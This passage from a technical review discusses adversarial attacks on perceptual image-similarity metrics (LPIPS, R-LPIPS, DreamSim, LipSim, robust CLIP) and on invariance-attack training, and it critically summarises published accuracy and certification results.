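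They also certified the spam detectors by solving a linear program that bounds the worst case. For the uniformly trained network, they could certify 34.7% of spam accounts under a uniform limit and 80.2% under a Mahalanobis limit, both with ε = 0.3. They take this as a sign that non-uniform limits give better certification, but the same ε allows different changes under the two limits. Switching the training from uniform to Mahalanobis raised the certified share only from 80.2% to 81.3% under the Mahalanobis limit, and from 34.7% to 43.0% under the uniform limit.

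### Can an attacker fool the distance itself?

A covariance estimated from attributes gives a fixed formula that treats the same change the same way for every record, whereas LPIPS depends on a neural network, which may itself be open to attack. If a barely visible change produces a large LPIPS distance, it falls outside the perceptual limit, and PAT does not train the classifier to resist it. The limit also includes any visible change that produces a small distance, even though such a change may alter what the image shows.

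Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first problem in *R-LPIPS*. They searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that maximize the LPIPS distance from the original image. The changes they found were nearly invisible, but for nearly all the ImageNet-100 test images the distance exceeded 0.5, which they take from Laidlaw and colleagues' work as the level at which people notice a difference.

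To make LPIPS harder to fool, Ghazanfari and colleagues retrain its channel weights on attacked images, which gives a new distance, R-LPIPS. The features stay fixed, so this tests how much changing a diagonal matrix can help. Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on one of the two distorted patches, agreement with human judgements rose by up to 5.2 points, but for colourised images it fell by 0.7 points. Ghazanfari and colleagues also report that R-LPIPS assigns much smaller distances to the images that fooled LPIPS. That is weaker evidence, because shrinking all the weights would also reduce these distances without making any comparison between images more reliable.

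They then attacked the PAT networks with a limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 0.0% and 4.3%. They conclude that stronger attacks easily break PAT. But a limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS may allow larger changes than the same limit in LPIPS. They also support their claim that the changes are invisible with example images rather than a study of human viewers. LPA, under its own limit, had already left PAT with little accuracy.

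LPIPS is still in use. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, lists it among the measures of how visible a perturbation is, but warns that such measures do not always match human perception. A newer alternative, DreamSim, combines the features of three large vision networks and measures the angle between the resulting vectors. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared distances on textures and found that DreamSim was the most consistent at placing two crops of the same texture closer together than a crop and an artificial imitation.

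DreamSim is just as easy to fool. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) tested it on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more similar to a third. DreamSim matched 96.2% of the choices on clean images, 46.3% after an L2 perturbation of size 0.5, and 0.9% after one of size 2.

### Distances with a guarantee

LipSim, their alternative, limits how far a perturbation can move the features. Its network f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and outputs vectors of length 1, and its distance d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If an attacker changes x by δ, the distance to another image y changes by

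|(f(x + δ) − f(x))ᵀf(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

No L2 perturbation can therefore change the distance by more than its own length. For a choice between images x₀ and x₁, the certified radius is

|d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

This is the previous section's margin formula for Euclidean distance, because the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1 is 2d. If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.1 and the vectors of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.4.

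Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim's features, then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS. LipSim agreed with those choices on 85.6% of clean images, more than ten points below DreamSim, but it still agreed on 72.2% under an L2 attack of size 2.

LipSim's certified agreement was only 11.2% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), whereas its agreement under an attack of size 0.5 was 82.9%. Fine-tuning with a larger margin raised certified agreement to 23.5% but lowered clean agreement to 82.9%. The radius is also small for a photograph. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel image by one step out of 255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.52.

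The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that Lipschitz-bounded networks need only a single pass to certify an input. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such classifiers to billions of parameters and reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on four datasets, including ImageNet. These advances could make distances like LipSim's more accurate, but higher certified accuracy in classification does not ensure closer agreement with human judgements of similarity.

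### Robust training can improve the distance

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, give up the guarantee and train the features against attacks. They fine-tune a copy of a large pretrained network such as CLIP. For each image, they search for the L-infinity perturbation that moves the copy's features furthest from the original network's features for the clean image, then train the copy to reduce this distance. The method needs no labels or human judgements of similarity.

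The table shows agreement with the human choices in NIGHTS before and after this fine-tuning. The attacks alter the image that people compared the other two to.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO after fine-tuning | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

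Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it improved agreement with people. LipSim had 61.8% agreement at the same L2 limit. Croce and colleagues criticise both LipSim and R-LPIPS for losing too much performance on clean images.

Croce and colleagues used 100 steps of adaptive PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This loss hid the errors of the RBF-block network, but saturation is less of a concern here because the two scores are cosines. They differ by at most 2, so the softmax cannot saturate unless they are multiplied by a large constant. Still, the figures are upper bounds from a single type of attack. On BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches behind LPIPS, the fine-tuned CLIP network's agreement fell to only 20.3% under the L-infinity attack.

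The distance has no trained matrix and measures only the angle between two feature vectors, so the whole improvement comes from the network. Croce and colleagues apply it to tasks such as image retrieval and the detection of unsafe images. In detecting unsafe images, it kept 75% accuracy under an attack of 8/255, while the competing distances fell below 40%. Such a distance may also set better limits for adversarial training, but success in retrieval does not establish that.

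### Changes that should alter the prediction

Any limit on perturbation size assumes that the true class stays the same within it. If the limit is too large, an attacker can turn a 3 into an 8 while the network still predicts 3. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022) call this an invariance attack in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*. The more usual sensitivity attack changes the prediction but not the true class. The paper cites earlier work showing that training against sensitivity attacks within a pixel-wise limit can make a network more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

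Ovalle and colleagues try to reduce both errors with the triplet loss of Mao and colleagues, which uses a fixed angular distance and no learned matrix. They add one triplet term for images from sensitivity attacks and another for images from invariance attacks. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Clean | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
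| Adversarial training | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity term | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both terms | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The sensitivity term alone made invariance attacks more effective, as the earlier work suggests. Adding the invariance term more than reversed this effect, for a net gain of 2.1 points over adversarial training.

Ovalle and colleagues call these results preliminary. The sensitivity attack was the one-step FGSM, the only dataset was MNIST, and the table does not show how much the runs varied. The published loss is also ambiguous about which natural image it pulls an invariance-attack image towards. If it is the original, the loss would train the network not to respond to a change it should respond to, so the term makes sense only if the natural image belongs to the new class.
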